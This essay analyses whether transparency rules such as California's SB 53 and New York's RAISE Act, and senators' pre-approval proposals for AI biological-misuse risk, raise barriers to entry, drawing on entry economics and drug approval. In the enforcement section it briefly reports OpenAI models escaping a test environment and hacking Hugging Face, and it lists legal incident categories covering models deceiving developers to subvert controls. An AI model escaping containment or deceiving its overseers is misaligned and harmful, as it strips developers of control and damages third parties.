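# Transparency Rules and Pre-Approval Rules for Biological Misuse of AI as Barriers to Entry

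## What makes a safety rule a barrier to entry?

Biological misuse rules are legal duties on AI developers that aim to stop their models from helping people make or use biological weapons. They are usually part of a wider law on catastrophic risk, and they apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since at least 2023, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over whether such rules, whatever their effect on safety, also protect the companies that already build these models from new competitors.

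Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten frontier developers in the United States and put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They list help with developing or deploying biological weapons among the risks that such systems may soon pose, but stress that there is much disagreement about when these risks will arise and how to measure them.

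Concern about biological weapons reached legislators largely through early demonstrations. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise was followed by press coverage and by proposals to register language models, license them, or stop developing them. Guha and colleagues were unconvinced because they found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. Their objection concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Uplift is still the right thing to ask about, although a comparison based on the chatbots of 2023 settles little about later models.

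The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that if only licensed companies may build state-of-the-art systems, a handful of firms will end up controlling the market. It adds that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. Guha and colleagues make the milder claim that some proposals could favour powerful incumbents even while advancing legitimate public objectives. Their claim is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A rule can protect large laboratories even if nobody meant it to, and a laboratory's enthusiasm for a rule is weak evidence that the rule protects it.

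### The release test

The essay targets licences, which are rules under which a developer needs permission to release a model, even after it has met every other requirement.

A transparency-only rule, such as California's SB 53, requires a developer to publish and report certain information but lets it decide for itself whether to release a model. A pre-approval rule makes release unlawful until a public authority has licensed or cleared the model. Several senators and at least one laboratory chief have proposed pre-approval rules for AI.

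Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, find the same dividing line in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a firm to test a drug, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell call this combination of mandatory tests and a veto "approval regulation", and they point out that governments can require tests without holding a veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government but did not require them to get approval.

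They also argue that most of the expense of drug approval comes from the experiments before the agency's decision, and little from the decision itself. A transparency-only rule that demanded equally elaborate experiments could therefore cost a developer nearly as much as a licence would, even though the regulator couldn't block release. A veto does add some cost, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, which gives the firm a reason to run more tests.

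Guha and colleagues compare four kinds of rule that policymakers have proposed for AI: disclosure to the public, registration with a government body, licensing, and audits. They sort the rules by whether the public gets information, whether the government reviews or approves anything, and whether the duty applies before the product reaches the market. The last column below adds the release test.

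| Instrument | Public information | Government review or approval | Duty before release | Release without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Limited | Yes | Yes, if filing is enough |
| Licensing | Maybe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless an official must accept the audit first |

A registration rule may require a developer to file papers before launch without requiring anyone's consent, so a duty that applies before release does not necessarily give anyone the power to block the release.

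A rule's label also doesn't always match how it works. Pesticide "registration" in the United States is effectively licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates a product's costs and benefits and then decides whether to approve it. Guha and colleagues describe similar cases for AI. An audit rule works as a licensing regime if officials must review the audit before a developer may deploy its model. A disclosure rule can work as a licence or a ban if it is so expensive to follow that only a few firms could afford to comply. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, says that many of the concerns about licensing, including market concentration, also apply to disclosure, registration and auditing.

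Transparency-only and pre-approval rules are therefore better seen as the ends of a range. The release test shows who makes the final decision, but it doesn't measure how heavy the duties are. Guha and colleagues still expect licensing to harm competition more than disclosure or registration would, although they had no AI licensing regime to measure and argue mostly by analogy with drugs, medical devices and licensed occupations.

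### What economists mean by a barrier

"Barrier to entry" has at least two standard definitions, and whether a safety rule counts as a barrier depends on which one is used. *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) describes both. The economist Joe Bain, who wrote the first thorough study of the subject, measured barriers by how far established firms can keep their prices above the lowest average cost of production in the long run without attracting new firms. George Stigler defined a barrier more narrowly, as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in the industry do not bear.

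A rule that costs every developer the same amount is not a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, because newcomers and incumbents pay alike. It may well be one under Bain's definition, and a small model by Schmalensee shows why.

In the model, demand is Q = 1 − P, so the price P falls as total output Q rises. Each firm chooses its output in light of what the others produce. Production costs nothing, so a firm's only expense is the sunk cost of entering, which it can't recover by leaving. Before subtracting that cost, a firm alone in the market charges 1/2 and earns 1/4. If a second firm joins, the price drops to 1/3 and each earns 1/9. N newcomers can all make a profit alongside the first firm only if each newcomer's sunk cost is below 1/(N + 2)².

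If entry costs 0.12 for every firm, including the incumbent, a newcomer stays out because it would earn only about 0.111 after entering. The incumbent keeps the whole market and the higher price, even though both firms face the same cost. The newcomer's decision depends on whether its earnings would cover its own entry cost, not on how that cost compares with the incumbent's.

Not every cost imposed on all firms benefits the incumbents. In Schmalensee's second model, there are many tiny potential entrants, each able to make one small unit. A larger sunk cost makes entry less attractive and raises the price that buyers pay. But if all the incumbents merged and tried to raise the price further, new firms would enter until it fell back to its previous level, so the cost gives the incumbents no market power.

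Frontier AI, with its five to ten American firms and very high development costs, resembles the first model much more than the second. Even in that model, a uniform cost deters entry only if it is large enough. If entry cost 0.05 instead of 0.12, two newcomers would enter, because the ceiling for two is 1/16, or 0.0625. Adding 0.005 to every firm's costs would keep neither of them out, though the incumbent would pay more.

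A modest compliance cost may still matter when combined with another barrier to entry. In *Technical Appendix to "What Is a Barrier to Entry?"*, McAfee, Mialon and Williams build a model in which economies of scale do not delay entry on their own, but brand loyalty does, and it delays entry for longer when economies of scale are also present. A fixed compliance cost (one that doesn't grow with the firm's sales) is a source of economies of scale. If their result carries over, the cost of complying with a safety rule could be harmful in a market where customers are already reluctant to switch, even if it would be harmless in an open one.

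Economists have also studied whether firms use such costs on purpose. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, observed that a company can drive out competitors by raising their operating costs instead of cutting its own prices. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, added that the tactic works even if the rival stays in business, because higher costs weaken it. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a classic case from American law. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from competing producers, though it bought no electricity from those utilities itself.

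A safety rule could serve the same purpose if a large laboratory pressed for duties that it already meets and a newcomer doesn't. But the tactic works only if the rule costs the rival more. It therefore helps to distinguish a barrier from an "incumbent advantage", which is a difference in cost, time or chance of approval that favours firms already in the market over those trying to enter. A cost that is equal for both can be a barrier in Bain's sense without creating an incumbent advantage. A law that exempts models already on sale does create one, at least for a while, because the newcomer pays for its first model and the incumbent pays nothing until its next. A law can also favour newcomers, as SB 53 does by placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

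Showing that a rule is a barrier to entry doesn't settle whether keeping a firm out is bad on balance. In Schmalensee's first model, an extra entrant always helps buyers but can lower total welfare, because it spends its sunk cost partly to capture profits that another firm was already making. The model also leaves out the benefits of preventing a biological attack.

### A condition for entry

Both of the standard definitions are about the long run. Schmalensee notes that policymakers also care how quickly new competitors arrive, and that economists had produced very little theory, and essentially no systematic evidence, on what slows them down. For rules that may involve months of review, time has to be in the calculation from the start. A simple version says that a firm enters if

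p × R(d) > K + F + b × d

On the left, p is the chance that the authorities approve the model's release, and R(d) is the value of a launch that comes d months late. On the right, K is the cost of developing the model, F is the fixed compliance cost, and b is the firm's monthly spending on salaries, computing capacity and rent while it waits. A firm that goes by expected value doesn't start if its expected earnings, on the left, are smaller than its costs, on the right.

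A hypothetical company would spend K = $200 million to develop one model, which is towards the bottom of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan give. A launch with no delay is worth $300 million, and that value falls by 10% for each month of delay, to $270 million after one month. Waiting costs b = $20 million a month. Approval is either certain or not required, so p = 1. With no rule, F and d are both zero, and the company enters because its expected gain is $300 million minus $200 million, or $100 million.

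A pure transparency-only rule leaves p at 1 and adds little or nothing to d, so it affects entry almost entirely through F, the compliance cost. F alone would have to reach $100 million to keep out the invented entrant. At that level, the disclosure rule would become what Guha and colleagues describe, a ban in practice, at least for this firm. A compliance cost of only $5 million would keep out a company with a thinner margin, whose launch was worth $205 million. A pre-approval rule can also raise F, but it can lengthen d and push p below 1 as well.

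The formula is crude. It overstates the barrier to entry by treating a refused model as worthless, when the developer might repair it and apply again. It also understates the barrier by using averages. A firm could comfortably satisfy the condition and still fail because it ran out of cash in the second month of waiting, or because its investors wouldn't put up $200 million if there were even a small chance of refusal.

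This calculation includes nothing about the incumbent, which matches Schmalensee's result that an entrant's decision depends on its own costs and prospects. The incumbent matters when we compare how the same rule treats a firm that is already selling. An established laboratory still earns revenue from its other products during a review. It can also spread part of F over several models. One safety framework (the developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and responds to the results) can cover every model a company makes, but the company has to run and pay for separate tests on each model. The hypothetical entrant has only one model, which carries all of F, and the company earns nothing until that model launches.

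## What do transparency rules such as California's SB 53 require?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. It took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large developers, so the hypothetical entrant would face only a few of them.

Descriptions of SB 53 often get these duties wrong because legislators amended the bill late. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, lists the amendments. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

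### One model's path through the law

Under SB 53, a developer becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a start-up with no revenue counts as large if a technology giant controls it, but not if it is independent.

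No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to release a model. The Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". For example, a developer must explain its approach to outside evaluation but doesn't have to hire an evaluator.

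SB 53 covers biological weapons through its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The others are carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping control.

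SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion in effect makes uplift part of the legal standard. The pointers to pathogens that Guha and colleagues found by browsing Wikipedia would not count. But SB 53 doesn't define expert-level assistance or tell developers how to test for it. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any specific test.

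Some of the risk arises before release, while a company is using the model internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office, and they stay confidential.

When the model is released, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. The entrant's report has seven items:

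- its web address
- a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

Nothing on this list concerns biological weapons. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include all of this in a system card, the technical document they commonly publish with a new model.

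A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model. There is no waiting period, and no official has to accept the report. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries and reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to delay or block a release. The Attorney General can sue only over a violation. A large developer may still have to wait if the framework it wrote for itself requires more tests or safeguards.

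After release, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

For biological misuse, these deadlines may start very late. The California Legislature defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

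- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If someone used a model to plan a biological attack and the police arrested them before anyone was hurt, the incident would probably fit none of the four categories, although a regulator would want that kind of warning. The Assembly committee records that late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

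A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Biological test results are obvious candidates for redaction, since a precise account of where a model helps with biological misuse could be useful to an attacker.

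SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems that outsiders can't see. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them if they have reasonable cause to report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter.

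Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. They apply only to large frontier developers, which can be fined for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or failing to comply with their own frameworks. The small entrant would break the law if it skipped its transparency report, but it would face no fine under the penalty section.

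SB 53 could make entry a little easier. It sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others cheaper access to computing power. The CalCompute provision takes effect only if California funds it.

### Why California chose publication

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, *California's SB 53*, lists the SB 1047 requirements that the second bill left out. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. It would also have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

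SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $100 million of computing, those caps were $10 million and $30 million, compared with SB 53's $1 million per violation.

SB 1047 wouldn't have created a licence either, but it would have imposed substantial fixed costs before a developer knew whether its model would work. Critics also called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch off other people's copies.

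In his veto message, Newsom asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.

The argument for transparency is mostly that developers study their own models internally, so the public and the government depend on them for information. In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature endorsed the group's principles and observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Compulsory reporting would fill those gaps, and incident reports would alert officials to emerging dangers. The legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies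 behind the frontier, though they added that these companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, because officials will struggle to set standards for models if they don't know what the models can do. It is a weaker argument for requiring nothing more, because SB 53 doesn't provide for anyone to act before release if disclosure reveals that a model is dangerous.

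The politics of SB 53 also do not fit a simple story of regulatory capture. Anthropic, one of the large laboratories, supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version that legislators passed would have banned deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Gluck finds that the signed version has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition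 of catastrophic risk as California's law, and almost the same publication duties. The main differences are in administration and enforcement.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement, renew it every two years and share the programme's costs |
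| Changes to the rules | A state department recommends new definitions and legislators decide | The Department of Financial Services can make rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Dedicated whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

New York's registration rule is the closest either law comes to requiring permission. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. But the statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, not the model or its risks, so officials can't use it to judge whether the model is safe.

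The 72-hour deadline applies to every frontier developer, unlike registration, so it may matter more to an entrant. An established laboratory probably has staff on call who can investigate and report within three days. A small company may have to take engineers off other work, and it must report once it has reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if it is still working out what happened.

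New York's Department of Financial Services can use its rulemaking power to shape how the RAISE Act works without a new statute, which makes future costs harder to predict than in California, where extending SB 53 to smaller developers would take a new statute. New York's Attorney General can also seek an injunction, so a court could in principle order a developer to stop doing something, but only after the state had brought a case.

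### What developers have published

SB 53 depends heavily on the quality of the frameworks that developers write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

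The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a framework breaks the law. Some of the twelve companies, such as Cohere and Magic, may not meet SB 53's thresholds. The researchers also judged only the text of the frameworks, and the companies' actual practices may be better or worse.

Their findings about wording matter more for enforcement, because it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to do what it considers appropriate. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

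When a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether such explanations let a reader see what has changed. The study split frameworks into individual commitments, traced each one from one version to the next, and checked whether the developer's account of the revision disclosed the change.

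Zhu counted 392 material changes to commitments across eight revisions that came with some account of the changes. For 64% of the changes, the account did not tell readers which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, it did not even point to the commitment or the general class it belonged to.

Across the twelve revisions Zhu studied, 75% of the changes other than new commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, developers failed to disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind had a threshold that gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example. It replaced this with a threshold that had no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

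These figures rest on many judgements about what counts as a material change. Language models made the first judgements and ran all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, settled the disagreements. Different models agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened, but less well on whether an announcement had fully disclosed the change. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

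The law doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow so far. On the strict standard, developers left 60% of changes undisclosed in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect. Part of the problem is that SB 53 requires developers to explain why they changed a framework but not to list the changes. Zhu proposes requiring such a list or a marked-up copy. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest, so this improvement would probably take little work.

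### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have applied them.

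OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in its tests. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

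The dispute was about cybersecurity, but a similar one could easily arise over biology. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice "meaningful" help, but let the developer decide after testing what "meaningful" means.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over safety, apparently under older laws. The case concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the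 suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53.

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may help explain this. A developer would have to report an attack that injured nobody only if it caused catastrophic harm or involved a model deceiving the developer in the way the law describes.

### Does a published promise bind a developer?

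Critics object that publication alone protects very little. A developer writes its own standard, decides whether it has met that standard, and can release the model either way. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than that developers adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

The penalty is also small, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation. If a large developer's launch lost value as fast as the hypothetical entrant's, waiting a month to finish its biological safeguards would cost it $30 million, so the fine would equal about one day's delay. The fine also comes after the release, when a biological attack may already have happened and the developer can no longer withdraw an open-weight model.

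Defenders can reply that publication lets outsiders check developers' claims. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both a framework and an account of how it tested the model. Employees who know that a published claim is false are protected if they report it to the Attorney General. SB 53 also doesn't change developers' duties under other laws, so the $1 million cap doesn't limit what a developer could have to pay for a broken promise. In the Hugging Face case, California argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, and the profits it wants OpenAI to give up could far exceed $1 million. No court has tested those claims yet.

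The reply shows that transparency can help expose a careless developer. It explains less convincingly how the law would stop one in time, which is harder and more important with biological weapons.

How much SB 53 restricts a developer depends mostly on how the developer words its own framework. Suppose a framework promised that the company would not release a model that gave expert-level help with biological weapons until an outside team had tried and failed to get past the model's safeguards. SB 53 would make that promise a legal duty, so releasing the model without the test would be a violation. If the framework said only that the company "may consider" delaying release, there would be almost nothing to violate.

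A developer can also replace the first promise with the second. It has 30 days to publish a material modification, and SB 53 doesn't expressly stop it from releasing a model in the meantime. A court might hold that the old version applies until the new one is published, but the text doesn't settle this.

The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, since precise promises create a legal risk that vague ones don't. There is no clear sign yet that companies are acting on this incentive. In Zhu's small sample, 78% of the changes made before SB 53 took effect weakened existing commitments, compared with 72% of those made afterwards.

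This looseness has an advantage for competition. An entrant that grows past $500 million in revenue must write a framework and comply with it, but SB 53 doesn't require that framework to match the strictest promises of larger rivals.

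## What would approval before release require?

A pre-approval rule would move the final decision on release from the developer to an official. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two parts of approval regulation, mandatory tests and a veto, strengthen each other. A firm follows the agency's testing methods closely because it can't sell the product otherwise, and the agency can make an informed decision because it has the test results.

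### How drug approval works

A drug company starts by testing a new molecule on animals. To study it in people, the company needs the FDA to accept it as an "investigational new drug". Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients. The agency sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. The company then compiles everything, including data on manufacturing, into an enormous dossier, which the agency uses to decide whether the company may sell the drug.

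The agency keeps some power after approval. It can order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of harm, change the warnings on the label, or take the drug off the market. But companies have less reason to act quickly once they are selling the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

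In an AI version, a developer might register its model, run prescribed tests of how much the model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, and submit the results with a description of its safeguards. Officials could approve the release, refuse it, or allow it only for vetted customers. If new dangers emerged, they could order the company to stop offering a model hosted on its own servers. An open-weight model couldn't be withdrawn this way once people had downloaded it, so control over its release would depend almost entirely on the initial decision.

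Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the trials, so a fast decision wouldn't make an approval system cheap. An agency that promised an answer within a week could still require a year of experiments, which the developer would have to pay for before it knew whether it could sell the model. Drug companies can at least use their trials to show doctors and patients whether a drug works, but a developer would learn much less from tests for biological misuse about whether anyone will want its product.

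Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well, because they will need approval for future products. A good reputation with the agency can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. This incentive helps safety, but a newcomer has no reputation yet. In the entry condition, an established laboratory could therefore have a higher p and a lower d than a new firm with an equally safe model. Carpenter and Ezell don't estimate how large this effect is.

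### What an approval system needs

Drug approval depends on several conditions that frontier AI may not meet, including a stable product. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. If every change needs a new approval, the fixed compliance cost recurs each time. If changes don't need approval, people may be using a model quite different from the one officials approved.

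Regulators also need to be able to measure the risk. Drug regulators know that drugs can damage the liver, and how to look for this damage and estimate its probability. Nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks, so AI regulators would have to rely on indirect evidence, and it isn't clear what result should count as a pass. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

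Then somebody has to check that the tests took place. Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all take part in drug trials, so a company would struggle to hide a trial. An AI developer can test a model privately and choose what to write down. Banks can keep secrets too, but American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable group of examiners for AI.

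Finally, the ban on unapproved products has to be enforceable. Health insurance helps in medicine, since insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments from recognised providers. Data-centre operators could help in AI, because training a frontier model uses so much computing power that they could notice and report it. This would work less well for smaller models and for laboratories abroad.

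All of this is easier with only a few firms to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suggest, without claiming to prove it, that approval regulation may partly depend on an oligopoly, a market that a few large firms dominate. If so, strict approval would be harder to combine with many competitors. Even if officials didn't favour the incumbents, each new developer would make their job harder.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective AI approval may not exist yet, but they don't think approval is impossible. American drug regulation also started without a veto over most drugs. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Officials could similarly use reporting laws such as SB 53 to learn what to test for. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge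 that if officials learn gradually, the first severe failure might be one that society can't easily recover from.

### Three American proposals

Three proposals from U.S. senators would give officials very different powers, though people often describe all three as approval schemes. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a licensing system in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short document from Blumenthal's office. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in December 2024. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025.

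| | 2023 framework | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names biological weapons risk | No | Yes | No |
| Developer's main duty | Hold a licence | Run an official test and submit the results | Take part in a federal testing programme |
| Power to refuse release | Implied by the licence | Yes | None stated |
| Deadline for officials | None stated | 90 days for each review | None stated |
| Fines | None stated | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |

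The 2023 framework covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. This sounds more like licensing a company than approving each of its models, although the framework is too brief for us to be sure. It includes conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, to reduce the risk of capture. It doesn't set out what test result would justify refusing a licence. The Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, supported the plan but wanted any legislation to specify which systems would need a licence.

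The 2024 bill is the most directly concerned with biological misuse. Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, said that the bill deals exclusively with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and the text bars officials from requiring its evaluations to test for anything else. A new office in the Department of Commerce would design the test and a rubric for judging the results, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. The office would also set a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without a frontier model, so the test would have to measure uplift over that baseline.

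Each developer would run the test itself and send the results to the office with a written notice. The Under Secretary in charge could review the model but wouldn't have to. After a review, the Under Secretary could prohibit release if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce the risk to national security. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

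The bill doesn't expressly stop a developer from releasing a model during the review. It bans the release of a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but a developer that had run the test and sent its notice could apparently release the model the next day. If the model were open-weight, a prohibition three months later would be almost useless. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to close this gap, because the bill lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, the bill would require developers to give notice and would let the Under Secretary prohibit a release, which is weaker than requiring developers to get permission first.

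The senators' earlier plan, the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024, in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents), would have required developers to get a licence before release. Officials could have cleared low-risk models for open release and restricted riskier ones to vetted customers or limited public use.

If regulations under the 2024 bill did make developers wait, the wait could exceed 90 days. The 90-day period starts when the Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. The Under Secretary would have to explain a refusal, and the developer could then ask for a second review of up to 90 days or appeal to the Secretary, who would also have 90 days. A single full 90-day review would turn the hypothetical entrant's expected gain into a loss.

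The 2024 bill opens with a statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but does little to help them. Its duties apply to all developers of covered models, with no revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. The bill allows a government standards agency to offer developers technical assistance but doesn't require it to.

The 2025 bill would require a developer to submit its model for testing before release, but the model wouldn't have to pass. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever material the department needs for it, which may include source code, training data and model weights. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks, but it would have no power to block a model because of poor results.

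Some press coverage used phrases that don't match the bill's text. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for operating without "government clearance", and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* referred to "pre-market approvals".

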